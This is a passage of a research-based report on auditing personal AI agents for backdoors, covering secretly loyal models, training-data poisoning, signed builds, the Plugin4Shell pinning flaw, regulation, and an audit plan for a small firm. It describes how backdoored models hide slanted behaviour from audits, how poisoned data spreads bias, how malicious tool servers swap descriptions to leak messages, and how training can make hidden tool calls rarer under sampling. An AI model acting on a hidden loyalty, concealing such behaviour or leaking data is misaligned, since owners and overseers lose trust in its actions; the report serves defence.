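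The audits were fairly weak, with only ten hand-written prompts per technique, each tried three times. The loyalty was also unreliable in conversations unlike those in its training, so there was sometimes nothing for an auditor to see. This probably explains much of the gap between these results and the 35.5% in AuditBench, where several behaviours appeared in everyday answers. A loyalty that slants an agent's shopping would appear far more often than one that is triggered only by a political extremist, but each slanted purchase would look much more innocent than advice to commit violence.

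### Inspecting the training data

A model maker can also check data for a loyalty before training on it. Lamerton and Roger mixed their poisoned conversations with harmless ones in different proportions. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each mixture on a five-point scale of how concerning they were. The table shows the precision of its top rating, which is the share of conversations with that rating that were poisoned.

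| Share of data that was poisoned | Conversations with the top rating | Poisoned ones among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

The monitor didn't clearly get worse as poisoned conversations became rarer. In each of the three samples, it gave the top rating to two harmless conversations and caught roughly a third to a half of the average number of poisoned ones expected in a sample of that size. Precision fell because there were fewer poisoned conversations to find. The counts are too small to conclude much more.

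In a real data set, poison would probably be much rarer, so most alarms could be false, as with scanners for malicious skills. Lamerton and Roger point out that a single correct alarm can be enough to start an investigation, but somebody would first have to recognise it among the false ones.

As in the earlier studies of poisoning, adding harmless data did not protect the models. With about the same amount of poisoned training, the loyalty still activated in 56% to 65% of intended cases.

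Loyalties may be easier to find in the training data than simple backdoors because they seem to need more examples. Lamerton and Roger trained a simple backdoor that answered one fixed sentence with another, and it worked every time after 896 examples. The loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 conversations to work 70% of the time, although many of those conversations were near misses.

The poisoned conversations in this experiment were also easy to spot because they encouraged political violence. Examples that teach a model to prefer one accounting package could look like ordinary helpful advice. Some attacks may leave nothing suspicious to read. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which a model was told to love the United Kingdom and then answered general questions. The researchers removed every explicit mention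 of the country from the answers, but other models trained on them still became more favourable to it. Even an AI judge given an exact description of the attack could not filter it out. However, a liking for a country is much simpler than a strategy for helping it, and nobody has shown that a full loyalty could spread this way.

Outsiders can influence the data too. Banerjee and Aarne report in *AI Integrity* (2026) that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that later became training data for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. The text gave users a way around the model's safety rules. Forethought argues that model makers may need a tamper-proof record of everything they train on, so they can check it if an audit finds something odd.

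### Is the threat addressable?

The position paper's main reason for optimism is that a secret loyalty has a specific principal. An auditor can list the people and organisations with the motive and means to train a loyal model, whereas there are too many possible trigger phrases to list. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates about 25 high-priority principals, mostly senior officials and heads of AI companies, and another 500 to 2,000 if the list includes technical staff with access to training.

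Even a short list requires a lot of testing, because an auditor must test each principal under many possible activation conditions. With 25 principals, 40 conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, an audit would take 20,000 conversations. With 2,000 principals, it would take 1.6 million. The list is also designed for threats to governments, while the principal behind a personal agent could be any company that sells things. An owner would do better to start from the agent's recommendations, since only a few companies sell any one product.

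The same essay argues that models from different companies can check each other, because one attacker is unlikely to have reached all of them. An owner can easily do this by asking a second company's model to compare the same accounting packages. Models without backdoors often disagree too, so a different answer is only a reason to look more closely. Phantom Transfer weakens the argument, because it worked between models from different companies. If companies train on text from one another's models, a bias in one could spread to others.

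Researchers agree less about how urgent the problem is. In January 2026, Forethought judged that questioning a model could probably catch a secret loyalty at that time, but that this might change as models got better at keeping secrets. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models still lacked the awareness and independence to scheme for an attacker in every situation, although they might soon gain them. The results of Lamerton and Roger, published in May, don't contradict these judgments, because the loyalty they studied stayed hidden by being narrow and required no scheming. Forethought had also warned that loyalties activated by a password are very hard for audits to catch, and a rare activation condition works much like a password.

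### The case for looking inside

If a loyal model decides that acting is too risky, its answer looks normal, but it still had to consider acting. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* suggests looking for traces of that decision in the model's internal activity, or for signs that it treats one organisation's interests as special. This is the main argument for a white-box audit, in which the auditor can inspect the weights. Lamerton and Roger did not try one, but they think it may work where questioning failed.

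Evidence so far is mixed on whether access to a model's internal activity helps auditors. In AuditBench, tools that read or changed this activity raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on the easiest group of models. On models with the stricter training against confessing, they did nearly four percentage points worse than chat alone. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reviews direct comparisons and also finds mixed results. Probes of internal activity did at least as well as text-only monitors on many tasks, but tools with access to the model's internals didn't help on others.

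Access to the weights is useful even to an auditor who never examines the model's internals. In AuditBench, auditing through ordinary chat, which resembles what most hosted services allow, succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools only change how the auditor prompts the model, but many hosted services don't permit prefilling or plain text completion, both of which anyone with the weights can do.

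### How realistic the test models are

The test models in these studies learned their hidden behaviour through brief extra training, which may make it unusually easy to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this with 61 small models that each had one of three harmless habits. The one most like slanted advice was a preference for Italian food. The researchers used seven training methods and adjusted them until each habit was about equally strong. White-box tools still varied greatly in how well they revealed the habits. A habit mixed into the model's normal training was often harder to find than one added afterwards. A habit that a second model learned from the first model's answers was usually much harder still to find.

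Test models can also make the tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that the extra training had damaged many published test models, leaving some of them repetitive or less capable. They retrained 80 of these with a gentler method. One white-box tool, which reads a model's half-finished predictions, improved most on the models that regained most of their general ability. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some audits failed because the test model was damaged.

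It is unclear how well these results apply to frontier models. The largest test model had 70 billion parameters, and a more capable model might hide a purpose better, though auditors would also have more capable investigators. The results are probably a better guide to the models that people download and run at home. Many of those are about the same size as the test models, and someone who repackages one can add a hidden loyalty with the same kind of short extra training.

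## What can signatures, build records and regulation prove about an agent?

Signatures and build records can show, often with certainty, where an agent came from and whether anyone changed it on the way to its owner. They don't check the agent for anything harmful, as scanners and audits do, and they can't show that the people who made the software were honest.

### Who released it

To sign a release, a software maker uses a program that computes the file's hash, a short code that identifies its exact contents, and turns the hash into a signature with the maker's private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the file. The check fails if a single character has changed or if someone made the signature with a different key.

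Checking a release's signature stops an attacker who swaps the file between the maker and the owner. Whoever altered the Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace could not have signed it as Anthropic without Anthropic's key, so a check against that key would have exposed the change. But a malicious publisher can sign a malicious release. Jia Tan, for example, put genuine signatures on the backdoored XZ packages.

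A thief who takes over a maker's release system may be able to produce genuine signatures too. In May 2026, attackers released a backdoored version of a plugin from Checkmarx, a software security company. An owner who checked only that the plugin was Checkmarx's official release would have installed the backdoor. Techzine's *Checkmarx Jenkins plugin compromised in new supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the same group had compromised two other Checkmarx tools in March, and that it mocked the company for failing to replace its passwords "again". Checkmarx told users to go back to a version from December 2025.

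The agent's owner also needs to know who holds the signing key. The person who uploaded postmark-mcp could have signed every version with their own key, and each signature would have been valid. For websites and much commercial software, companies called certificate authorities vouch for who owns each key, but they can fail too. In October 2026, a researcher showed that eight certificates run by eMudhra, a certificate authority in India, had private keys so weak that anyone could work them out from the public certificates. An attacker with those keys could have issued false certificates that many programs would accept, according to Kudelski Security (2026). eMudhra revoked all eight the day after the report, but some programs never check for revoked certificates. Nobody has confirmed an attack that used the eight certificates.

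### Whether it is the copy that somebody reviewed

Pinning holds an agent to one version of a component. A pin can specify a version number, which relies on the registry never putting different files under the same number. Pinning to a hash of the files is stronger because the hash changes if the files do.

Pinning a component to the reviewed copy protects the owner if the supplier later turns malicious, as the one behind postmark-mcp did, or if an attacker takes over the supplier's account. It doesn't help if the reviewed copy already contained the backdoor, or if the component fetches its instructions from a web page, as AIR's landing-page skill did. The agent program also has to enforce the pin, and in 2026 four well-known coding agents were found not to enforce it.

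AIR published the flaw on September 17, 2026. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes how Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI installed plugins from marketplaces. A marketplace reviews a plugin and records a 40-character hash that identifies the exact snapshot of its code. The agent then asks Git, the standard tool for storing versions of code, for that snapshot. Git also lets a repository's owner give names to versions, and on some sites a name could look exactly like a hash. If the owner gave different code the same name as the pinned snapshot, Git delivered the different code. (Gemini CLI had a related fault with the same result.)

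None of the four agents compared the code it received with the version it had requested. Because the request succeeded, each agent reported a clean installation of the reviewed version. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a one-line fix that checks which snapshot is on the disk after the code is fetched and stops if it doesn't match the pin.

An attacker would have needed control of the plugin's repository, either as its author or by taking it over. A pin is meant to protect against that attacker. In earlier research on takeovers, AIR counted 925 hijacked skills, which reached 134,000 agents. Owners didn't have to do anything to receive the bad code. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) explains that Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, and each update repeated the faulty step.

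AIR found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June. The table combines AIR's account with Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), which compared AIR's claims with the vendors' pages on September 27.

| Agent | Vendor's response | What the vendor told users |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released June 16 | The release notes don't mention the fix |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0; AIR verified the fix on August 12 | The change log has a short entry on verifying plugins |
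| GitHub Copilot | No fix found by September 27 | GitHub points out that its own site blocks such names |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it | Google recommends its newer agent, Antigravity |

ilSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports GitHub's answer and the researchers' reply. GitHub is right that it rejects names that look like hashes, so the trick didn't work with plugins stored there. But Copilot also accepts plugins from other sites, and some, such as Bitbucket, allow such names. GitHub had promised in its documentation that a pinned plugin would stay the same even if its owner moved things around in the repository. Only a check inside the agent can guarantee this for every site.

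AIR's claims warrant some caution because it sells its own marketplace and says its customers were not affected. It calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, which is hard to accept because attackers had already exploited weaknesses in ClawHub and Cline. The flaw itself is well supported, since OpenAI's change log describes the missing check. *Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026), citing The Register, reported on September 21 that there was no known attack.

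### Whether the program matches its source

Most owners download a finished program, not the source code that reviewers read. A build is reproducible if anyone using the same source and tools gets the same file, byte for byte. Several people can then build the program independently and compare hashes. If their hashes match each other but not that of the official download, somebody has added something between the source and the download.

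To make a build reproducible, developers have to remove every detail that varies between builds, such as the current time, the name of a folder or the order in which a computer happens to list its files. Outsiders can then compare every release with its source code, as Cline and LiteLLM did with their own packages only after they were attacked.

Reproducible builds protect against a tampered build machine or a stolen publishing password. They don't help if the source code itself is malicious, as in the Amazon case. They also wouldn't have exposed the XZ backdoor if everyone had built from the release package, because all the backdoored builds would have matched.

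A backdoor can also come from the tools used to build the software. In a lecture published in 1984, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler (the program that turns source code into a runnable program) that adds a backdoor when it builds the login program of the Unix operating system. When it builds a new copy of itself, it gives the copy the same ability. The backdoor doesn't appear in any source code, and everyone who uses that compiler gets matching results, so comparing their builds would not reveal it. Building with a second, unrelated compiler can help expose it, but few projects do this.

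An alternative is a signed build record, often called provenance. The build service records which repository and source version it used, and signs the record. This takes less work because nobody has to repeat the build, but everyone has to trust the service. A registry or an owner that required a genuine build record could have rejected the bad Cline and LiteLLM versions, which attackers uploaded directly. The malicious Amazon release would have passed this check because Amazon's own build system produced it.

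All of this assumes that the owner has a copy of the program. The owner can't compute a hash of any part of the agent that runs on a vendor's servers.

### What is inside it

A component list, or software bill of materials, names the libraries a program contains and their versions. Its main use is to find affected software quickly. On November 17, 2026, the developers of OpenJDK, on which most versions of Java are built, fixed a serious flaw called Java4Shell. GitLab's *Java4Shell* (2026) advised companies to find every copy of Java they run, which they can do by searching an accurate list. Such a list would also have helped owners find LiteLLM if they had received it indirectly, through an agent framework.

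Lists are often incomplete, though, because the usual scanners read the records that a package manager keeps. In a Japanese version of the notice, GitLab (2026) warns that its default scan misses copies of Java bundled inside other products because they have no such record. GitLab's separate scan of the program files can find them.

A complete list of software components shows only their names and versions. In early March 2024, a perfect list for an affected Linux system would have included XZ 5.6.0, and nobody would have had a reason to object. The list becomes useful once someone publishes a warning about a version on it.

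Scanners recognise known flaws by a standard label, the CVE number, but some flaws are disclosed or fixed without one. In August 2026, the company Pillar Security privately reported that a flaw in OpenCode, a widely used open-source coding agent, let a malicious tool server run code on a Windows user's computer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026) reports that Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, considered malicious tool servers outside its threat model. Anomaly fixed the flaw on September 28 without a security notice or a CVE number. Pillar Security warned that scanners would therefore not alert users to update. Plugin4Shell also had no CVE number when AIR published it.

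A vendor who wants to hide a function can also leave it out of the component list, though a vendor who is only careless will probably list what its build system reports. An ordinary list omits much of what matters in an agent, such as the model, the chat template, the skills and the tool servers. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and training data, but vendors still have to fill them in.

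### Where the weights came from

Publishers can sign models as they sign programs. In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released a tool that hashes every file in a model's folder and signs the set of hashes. Checking the signature would reveal changes to the chat template as well as the weights, so it could help detect the template attack that Fogel and colleagues demonstrated.

A signature is less helpful for the compressed models that most people run at home. Compression changes the weights, so the original maker's signature no longer applies, and the volunteer who compressed the model can sign only in their own name. An owner with the signed original and a powerful enough computer can avoid this problem by compressing the model themselves.

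No signature reveals a backdoor that the publisher trained into the model. The owner of a program could use a reproducible build to check it. The equivalent for a model would be to repeat the training and compare the weights, but this doesn't work yet, for several reasons.

One obstacle to repeating a model's training is that most makers keep their training data and methods secret. A few publish them, such as the Allen Institute for AI with its OLMo models. Another obstacle is that repeating a large training run takes as much computing power as the original did, while rebuilding a program may take only minutes.

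The third obstacle is less obvious. Computers round the results of their calculations, so the order of the steps matters. With standard double-precision numbers,

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

Graphics chips add up thousands of numbers at once, and the order can vary between runs or types of chip. This changes the results slightly, and the differences grow over many training steps, so two honest runs on the same data can end with different weights. An auditor therefore has to accept some difference between runs, and a dishonest publisher may be able to hide a change within it.

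Proof-of-learning, a scheme that Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, addresses part of the problem. The publisher saves the model at regular points during training and records which data it used in between. An auditor then repeats a few of the segments. With 1,000 segments, repeating ten takes about 1% of the original computation. If the publisher cheated in 100 segments, ten random checks would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of catching at least one. If it cheated in only one, the chance would be 1%. Other researchers soon found ways to forge these records.

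That second figure matters because a backdoor doesn't need much training. The one in *SilentCall* took a few thousand conversations, which would fit easily into a single segment of a large run. An auditor would do better to repeat the final stages in full and check the earlier ones at random, though poisoned data can enter in those earlier stages too.

Differences in rounding are the easiest obstacle to remove. In 2024, Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh at Stanford had the publisher record how certain numbers were rounded, so that an auditor with a different type of chip could repeat the training and get exactly the same weights. The method worked for a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

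With a zero-knowledge proof, a publisher could prove that the weights came from a particular data set and method without showing the data to anyone. In 2024, Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues produced such proofs for an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters. Each training step took about 15 minutes to prove. At that rate, proving a short run of 10,000 steps would take 104 days, and the smaller model in *SilentCall* was 400 times as large as that network. A computer chip can also sign a record of what it ran, which is much faster, but then the auditor has to trust the chip's maker and the way the publisher set up the chip.

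Even a perfect proof would show only that the weights came from a certain data set. Somebody would still have to find any poisoned examples in it. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a publisher can also hide a backdoor in the random numbers used for training. Training records are closest to practical use for small fine-tuning jobs. A publisher who adapted an open-weight model with a few thousand examples could release them, and anyone could then read the examples and repeat the job in hours. An owner could reasonably prefer a publisher who does this.

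### What the rules require

The technical records are least reliable when a vendor wants to deceive its customers, because the vendor writes most of them. Laws and public commitments could in principle make up for this weakness. Two sets of rules include specific dates.

| Date | Rule | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| September 11, 2026 | EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers begin reporting flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe incidents |
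| December 31, 2026 | White House Accord | Companies form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls |
| January 31, 2027 | White House Accord | Companies have minimum internal standards in place, and aim to have held a board committee's review |
| December 11, 2027 | EU Cyber Resilience Act | The remaining duties apply, including security requirements, component lists and disclosure of fixed flaws |

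In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked the public for information on how to secure AI agents. The request covered agents that obey hostile text, agents built on poisoned models, and models that do harm without any attacker. In February, the center began a broader effort to develop standards for agents.

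NIST's request for information therefore covers both personal agents and deliberately poisoned models. But the request creates no duties, and NIST's guidance is generally voluntary for private companies. A dishonest vendor can therefore ignore the guidance, although an open-source project can follow it for free. NIST's work could still matter if large customers or other laws come to require it.

The Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) is an EU law on software and connected devices that companies supply on the EU market. It covers commercial agents that people install, and the vendor's servers if the agent can't do its job without them. It probably doesn't cover an agent that is purely an online service, though other EU laws may apply.

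A manufacturer that learns of an exploited flaw in its product has 24 hours to give the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller report. From December 2027 it must also protect users' data from unauthorised access, process only the data the product needs, and provide security updates. It has to keep a list of components that covers at least the libraries it uses directly, but it does not have to publish the list, so an owner may never see it.

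Another of the later duties requires manufacturers to disclose a flaw publicly once a fix is available, with enough detail for users to see whether it affects them, unless immediate publication would be too dangerous. This would change how vendors handle cases like Plugin4Shell. Release notes that leave out a security fix, as Claude Code's did, would be hard to reconcile with this duty.

The Act also requires automatic security updates to be on by default where that makes sense for the product. This conflicts somewhat with pinning, since background updates made Plugin4Shell so easy to spread. However, the Act also requires a simple way to turn off or postpone automatic updates, so an owner can choose to wait a few days.

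A hidden function that copied the owner's mail to the vendor would almost certainly break the law, but it might not be discovered, because most manufacturers assess their own products. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, authorities can demand documents, order a product off the market and impose fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act therefore makes a deliberate backdoor more expensive for a vendor that gets caught, but it probably does less to help authorities find one.

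Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have signed the White House Accord, which President Trump announced on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. It applies to companies that train and release frontier models, the most advanced ones. Signatories promise internal controls, a team that tests the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the rest. The deadlines come from a December 3 meeting, summarised in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026).

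If an owner runs OpenClaw with Claude or a GPT model, the Accord covers the model but not the agent program, the skills or the tool servers. No open-source project has signed it. It also doesn't cover someone who repackages a signatory's open-weight model.

The accord's wording also limits what it can do about a backdoor that the vendor wants. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor is to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the models must not access other systems "in unintended ways". Both phrases presumably refer to the company's intentions. An auditor might well catch an employee who had secretly trained a loyalty into a model, since the company's leaders didn't intend it. But if the leaders had ordered it, the controls could still be operating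 as intended.

The Accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so each company can choose both. The signatories have agreed to develop shared standards, which may narrow the differences. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that nobody audits the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from a rule requiring accreditation. The objection is still fair, because a company that picks and pays its auditor has some influence over how thorough the audit is.

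### Cost, and the burden on volunteers

When the European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in 2022, it estimated that companies would spend about €29 billion to comply. It expected the law to save companies €180 billion to €290 billion a year by preventing security incidents. The savings are much harder to estimate than the spending, because they come from attacks that don't happen. Small companies objected that fixed costs would burden them most. The final law lets the smallest firms use simplified paperwork and doesn't fine small firms for missing the 24-hour deadline.

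In April 2023, the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, raised a more basic objection on behalf of open-source developers. It warned that the draft could make it liable for code that it gives away and that other people use in their products. Legislators changed the text, and the Act now places no duties on people who contribute code to a project they aren't responsible for, or on developers who publish software without making a business of it. Foundations that support open-source software for commercial use have lighter duties, such as having a security policy and cooperating with the authorities, and they can't be fined. The foundation that looks after OpenClaw might fall into this group, depending on how it operates and is funded. A stranger who uploads a free skill to ClawHub would usually have no duties at all.

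These exemptions protect volunteers but leave owners less protected, because they cover many of the people who could most easily plant a backdoor. Legislators dealt with this by making the seller of the finished product responsible. A company that builds a commercial agent on OpenClaw has to check the components it uses, report any flaws it finds to their maintainers and share its fixes.

Volunteers may still feel the burden. A company that has to check a library will often first send its maintainer a list of questions, and a popular library can have thousands of such users. The maintainer has no legal duty to answer, but ignoring users' security questions is uncomfortable. XZ's maintainer was short of time when Jia Tan offered to help, and more unpaid work could make maintainers more likely to accept such offers. The Act allows for voluntary programmes in which somebody checks an open-source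 project once and all its users can rely on the result. That would spare the maintainer most of the questions, provided the companies that benefit pay for the check.

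## How would one audit a personal agent before trusting it with an inbox?

Suppose a firm of eight architects wants an agent to sort enquiries, draft replies and suggest appointments. The firm is considering an open-source agent program, a model that a volunteer has compressed, a mail tool server from npm, and three skills for invoices, scheduling and meeting notes. One employee can set up a network, but nobody is a security specialist.

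Most of the steps the firm needs appear in two pieces of government guidance from May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, produced with agencies from the US, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, covers agents in general. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* covers tool servers. Both are written for larger organisations and neither is mainly about backdoors, so the firm has to adapt them.

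### List the parts and cut the permissions

The employee starts by listing every part, its maker, its exact version and how it gets updates. The list includes more than the six obvious entries, because the model comes with a tokenizer and a chat template, and skills may send the agent to outside web pages. If a part carries a company's name, the employee checks with the company that it published that part. The NSA also advises choosing tool servers that somebody still maintains, since many popular ones have been abandoned.

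In this example, the employee can't find out who compressed the model, so the firm downloads the original from its maker and compresses it itself. The firm also drops the meeting-notes skill because it tells the agent to fetch its instructions from a website. This step takes the least work in the audit, because the firm doesn't have to test a part it doesn't install.

Next, the firm decides what the agent needs to do. The agent has to read one mailbox and write drafts, so it doesn't need to send or delete mail, browse the web or run commands. The Australian Signals Directorate cites an email assistant that can write to any inbox as an example of excessive access.

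The firm should set these limits in the mail service, because a setting in the agent program won't restrain a backdoor in the same program. Some services can issue an access token that allows reading and drafting but not sending. Others combine drafting with sending, so the firm may have to accept a weaker limit or use a different service. The NSA describes a similar problem with a tool server for GitHub, which could get access to all of a user's repositories. Malicious tools could then copy private files into public repositories.

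### Compare the files

The employee compares each release with the source code for the same version, and the chat template with the one the model's maker published. NSA recommends giving tool servers the strictest code review an organisation has. The mail server is small enough to read in full, so the employee checks all its code for recipients, addresses and connections that the server doesn't need for its job.

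This produces a list of differences, most of them harmless, and a saved copy of every approved file. The firm pins the agent to those copies and can compare later versions with them. A backdoor in both the source and the release won't show up as a difference, so the firm also has to watch the agent work.

### Run a copy with fake mail

The test copy runs on a spare computer that can't reach the office network. Gartner's Meghan Hollis says in IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI* that a company can build a sandbox from ordinary firewall rules and a separate section of its network, without a special product.

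The employee fills a new mailbox with about 200 invented messages, including enquiries, invoices and a password reset, and puts fake passwords and access keys where real ones would normally be. Each fake credential contains its own marker, as in SkillDetonate, so the firm can trace a leak to a particular file. Encryption can hide a marker from the log, though the log will still show the connection, so it helps if one fake password opens an empty account that the firm watches. A login to that account would show that somebody had stolen the password, even if its marker never appeared in the log.

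The firm should test the sandbox before testing the agent. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, says that in 2026 Anthropic's test machines were connected to the live internet while the models on them were told they were in an offline simulation. A misunderstanding with a testing partner caused the mistake.

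Cutting off the internet completely would hide malware that has to download something before it acts. The firm can instead send all connections through a proxy, a program that records them and can block them. It can then erase the computer after the test. Malware could still use the connection to attack other people, so somebody should watch the test and be ready to unplug the machine.

An auditor should run all the agent's parts together, since one can misuse another. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp tool server and a malicious one. The malicious server's tool descriptions got the agent to expose the user's WhatsApp messages. Inspecting the WhatsApp server alone would have revealed nothing wrong. The malicious server also showed a harmless description at installation and replaced it after its second use, so a tester who tried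 each tool once would have missed the attack.

### Change the conditions

Pallakonda and colleagues propose testing an agent under changing conditions, and testing more intensively wherever its behaviour starts to shift. They consider it an open question how to build such a test, but the firm can make a crude version.

The audit might cover four dates, three users, two languages, ten topics and three sets of tools. Trying every combination would take 720 runs (4 × 3 × 2 × 10 × 3), or 24 hours at two minutes each. A computer could manage that, but one person would struggle to read the results. Changing one condition at a time would take only 18 runs, but it would miss a backdoor that needs two conditions together, as those in *BADSKILL* did. A reasonable compromise is 40 carefully chosen runs, which are enough to include every pair of conditions at least once but could still miss a trigger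 that needs three.

To change the date, the employee has to change both the computer's clock and the date the agent program gives the model, because a backdoor might use either. Setting the clock far ahead makes many websites' security certificates look expired, so some connections will fail even without a backdoor.

One set of tools should include the command line, even though the firm won't allow it later, because a backdoor like SilentCall's might go undetected without it.

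### Scan the model and compare the records

Since the firm has the model's weights, it can run a trigger scanner such as Microsoft's and sample the model at high temperature with imitation tools. An attacker can make sampling less effective. When Pallakonda and colleagues trained their smaller model further, penalising the hidden call on ordinary requests, the rate of hidden calls at temperature 1.5 fell from 2.04% to as low as 0.98%. At the lowest rate, a tester would need about 400 samples instead of 190 for a 98% chance of seeing the call.

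The employee now has three records of each test run: what the agent told the user, which tool calls it made, and what left the computer according to the proxy and the mail service. The employee can let the agent send mail in the sandbox because the mailbox is fake. Suppose the agent reports answering one client and the tool call lists one recipient, but the mail service shows two. The tool server probably added the second. If the tool call itself lists two recipients, the model or the agent program is the more likely source. A connection that matches no tool call suggests hidden code in the agent program, a plugin or a tool server.

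NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests checking agents' reports against several independent monitoring systems.

### Decide, then repeat after updates

The firm should write down what would make it reject a part before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to explain away a problem in a tool it likes. It could reject any part that sends out a marked password, contacts an address nobody can explain, or differs from its source without a good reason.

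If the test finds nothing, the firm still has to decide how much to entrust to the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends expanding an agent's access in stages and using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken strictly, that advice rules out most inboxes, because they contain contracts and password resets. The architects could start with a mailbox that receives only new enquiries and let the agent write drafts there for a month.

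Each update requires another file comparison and another 40 runs, which take the computer about 80 minutes. The firm should also repeat the test every month or so, because some changes don't come as updates. The NSA warns that a tool server can often gain new capabilities after the owner has approved it, without further approval.

### Would these steps have caught the known cases?

| Case | What would probably have exposed it | What would have missed it | Evidence |
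|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils | Comparing the release package with the repository | A test run without the attacker's key | Inference; Freund noticed slow logins |
| Amazon Q Developer | Reading the source | Comparing release and source; a test run, because the code failed | Inference |
| LiteLLM | Comparing release and source; recording connections | Scanning the model | Inference; LiteLLM later checked other releases against their source |
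| postmark-mcp | Comparing versions; comparing sent mail with tool calls | Reading tool calls alone; testing only version 1.0.15 | Koi's software flagged the change between versions; the mail check is inference |
| ClawHub campaign | Reading the "prerequisites" | Scanning the model | Koi found the skills by examining the registry |
| Copied Paperclip skills | A recorded test run after the guide changed | The same run a month earlier | Zenity Labs found the theft this way; the miss is inference |
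| AIR's landing-page skill | Checking who owned the linked page; repeating the test after it changed | Scanning the files before the change | AIR reported that scanners missed it; the rest is inference |
| SilentCall | Changing the date and recording tool calls; high-temperature sampling | Benchmarks; asking the agent | Experiment with one payload |
| Chat-template backdoor | Comparing the template with the maker's | Scanning the weights | Hugging Face's scans missed it; the comparison is inference |
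| Narrow political loyalty | Possibly swapping names, if the tester suspected the right politician | Questions that didn't name the politician | Experiment with small models |

The table makes the audit look more effective than it would be in practice, because it is easy to choose the right check once the backdoor is known. An employee who compared XZ's release package with its repository would also have seen harmless differences, and might not have recognised the dangerous one. Still, the table suggests starting with reading the files and recording varied test runs, which could have exposed every case except the political loyalty, although AIR's skill might have needed a second test. Scanning the model would have helped only with SilentCall, so a firm short of time could reasonably skip it if the model comes straight from a maker it trusts.

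### Limits for when the audit misses something

**A separate account** lets the firm shut out the agent without shutting out a person. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns against giving agents a person's own password, because the records then can't show which of them acted. In October 2026, NIST followed this with ten principles in Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for a distinct identity for each agent and for access that is minimal, temporary and easy to revoke. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten. A separate account is also less convenient for the architects, because somebody has to share calendars and forward misdirected messages.

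**A spending limit** is easy to set if the agent has its own prepaid card. The firm should also cap its account with any paid AI service, since anyone who steals the access key can run up a bill there. The drawback is that legitimate purchases will sometimes fail until somebody adds money.

**Confirmation of irreversible acts** means that a person must approve deletions, payments and messages to new addresses. The Australian Signals Directorate says that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which acts need approval. Approval requests take away some of the benefit of having an agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that people can't start a large task and walk away if the agent keeps stopping to ask.

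**A list of approved destinations** blocks connections to any other address. NSA recommends enforcing it with an outgoing proxy. The list would not have stopped postmark-mcp's copies, but it would have stopped SilentCall's upload unless the firm had approved the storage service it used. This is probably the most inconvenient of the limits, because every new tool or website has to be added. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance for much the same reason.

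**Logs that the agent can't alter** should be kept on another machine or with the service that receives the agent's requests. They cause little daily inconvenience, but they contain clients' mail, so the firm has to protect them and eventually delete them, though not too soon. TechRadar reports that a false tip from one of Anthropic's models to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days. That wasn't a backdoor, but a firm that kept logs for only a month would have had no record of it to examine.

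**A plan for revoking credentials** lists every password and token the agent can use, where to cancel each one and who will do it. The firm should rehearse the plan and check that the old tokens stop working. Cline's staff deleted the wrong token when they tried to revoke one. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends credentials that expire when a job is finished. This gives a thief less time to use them, but somebody may have to log the agent in again. Revocation can't bring back mail that a thief has already copied.

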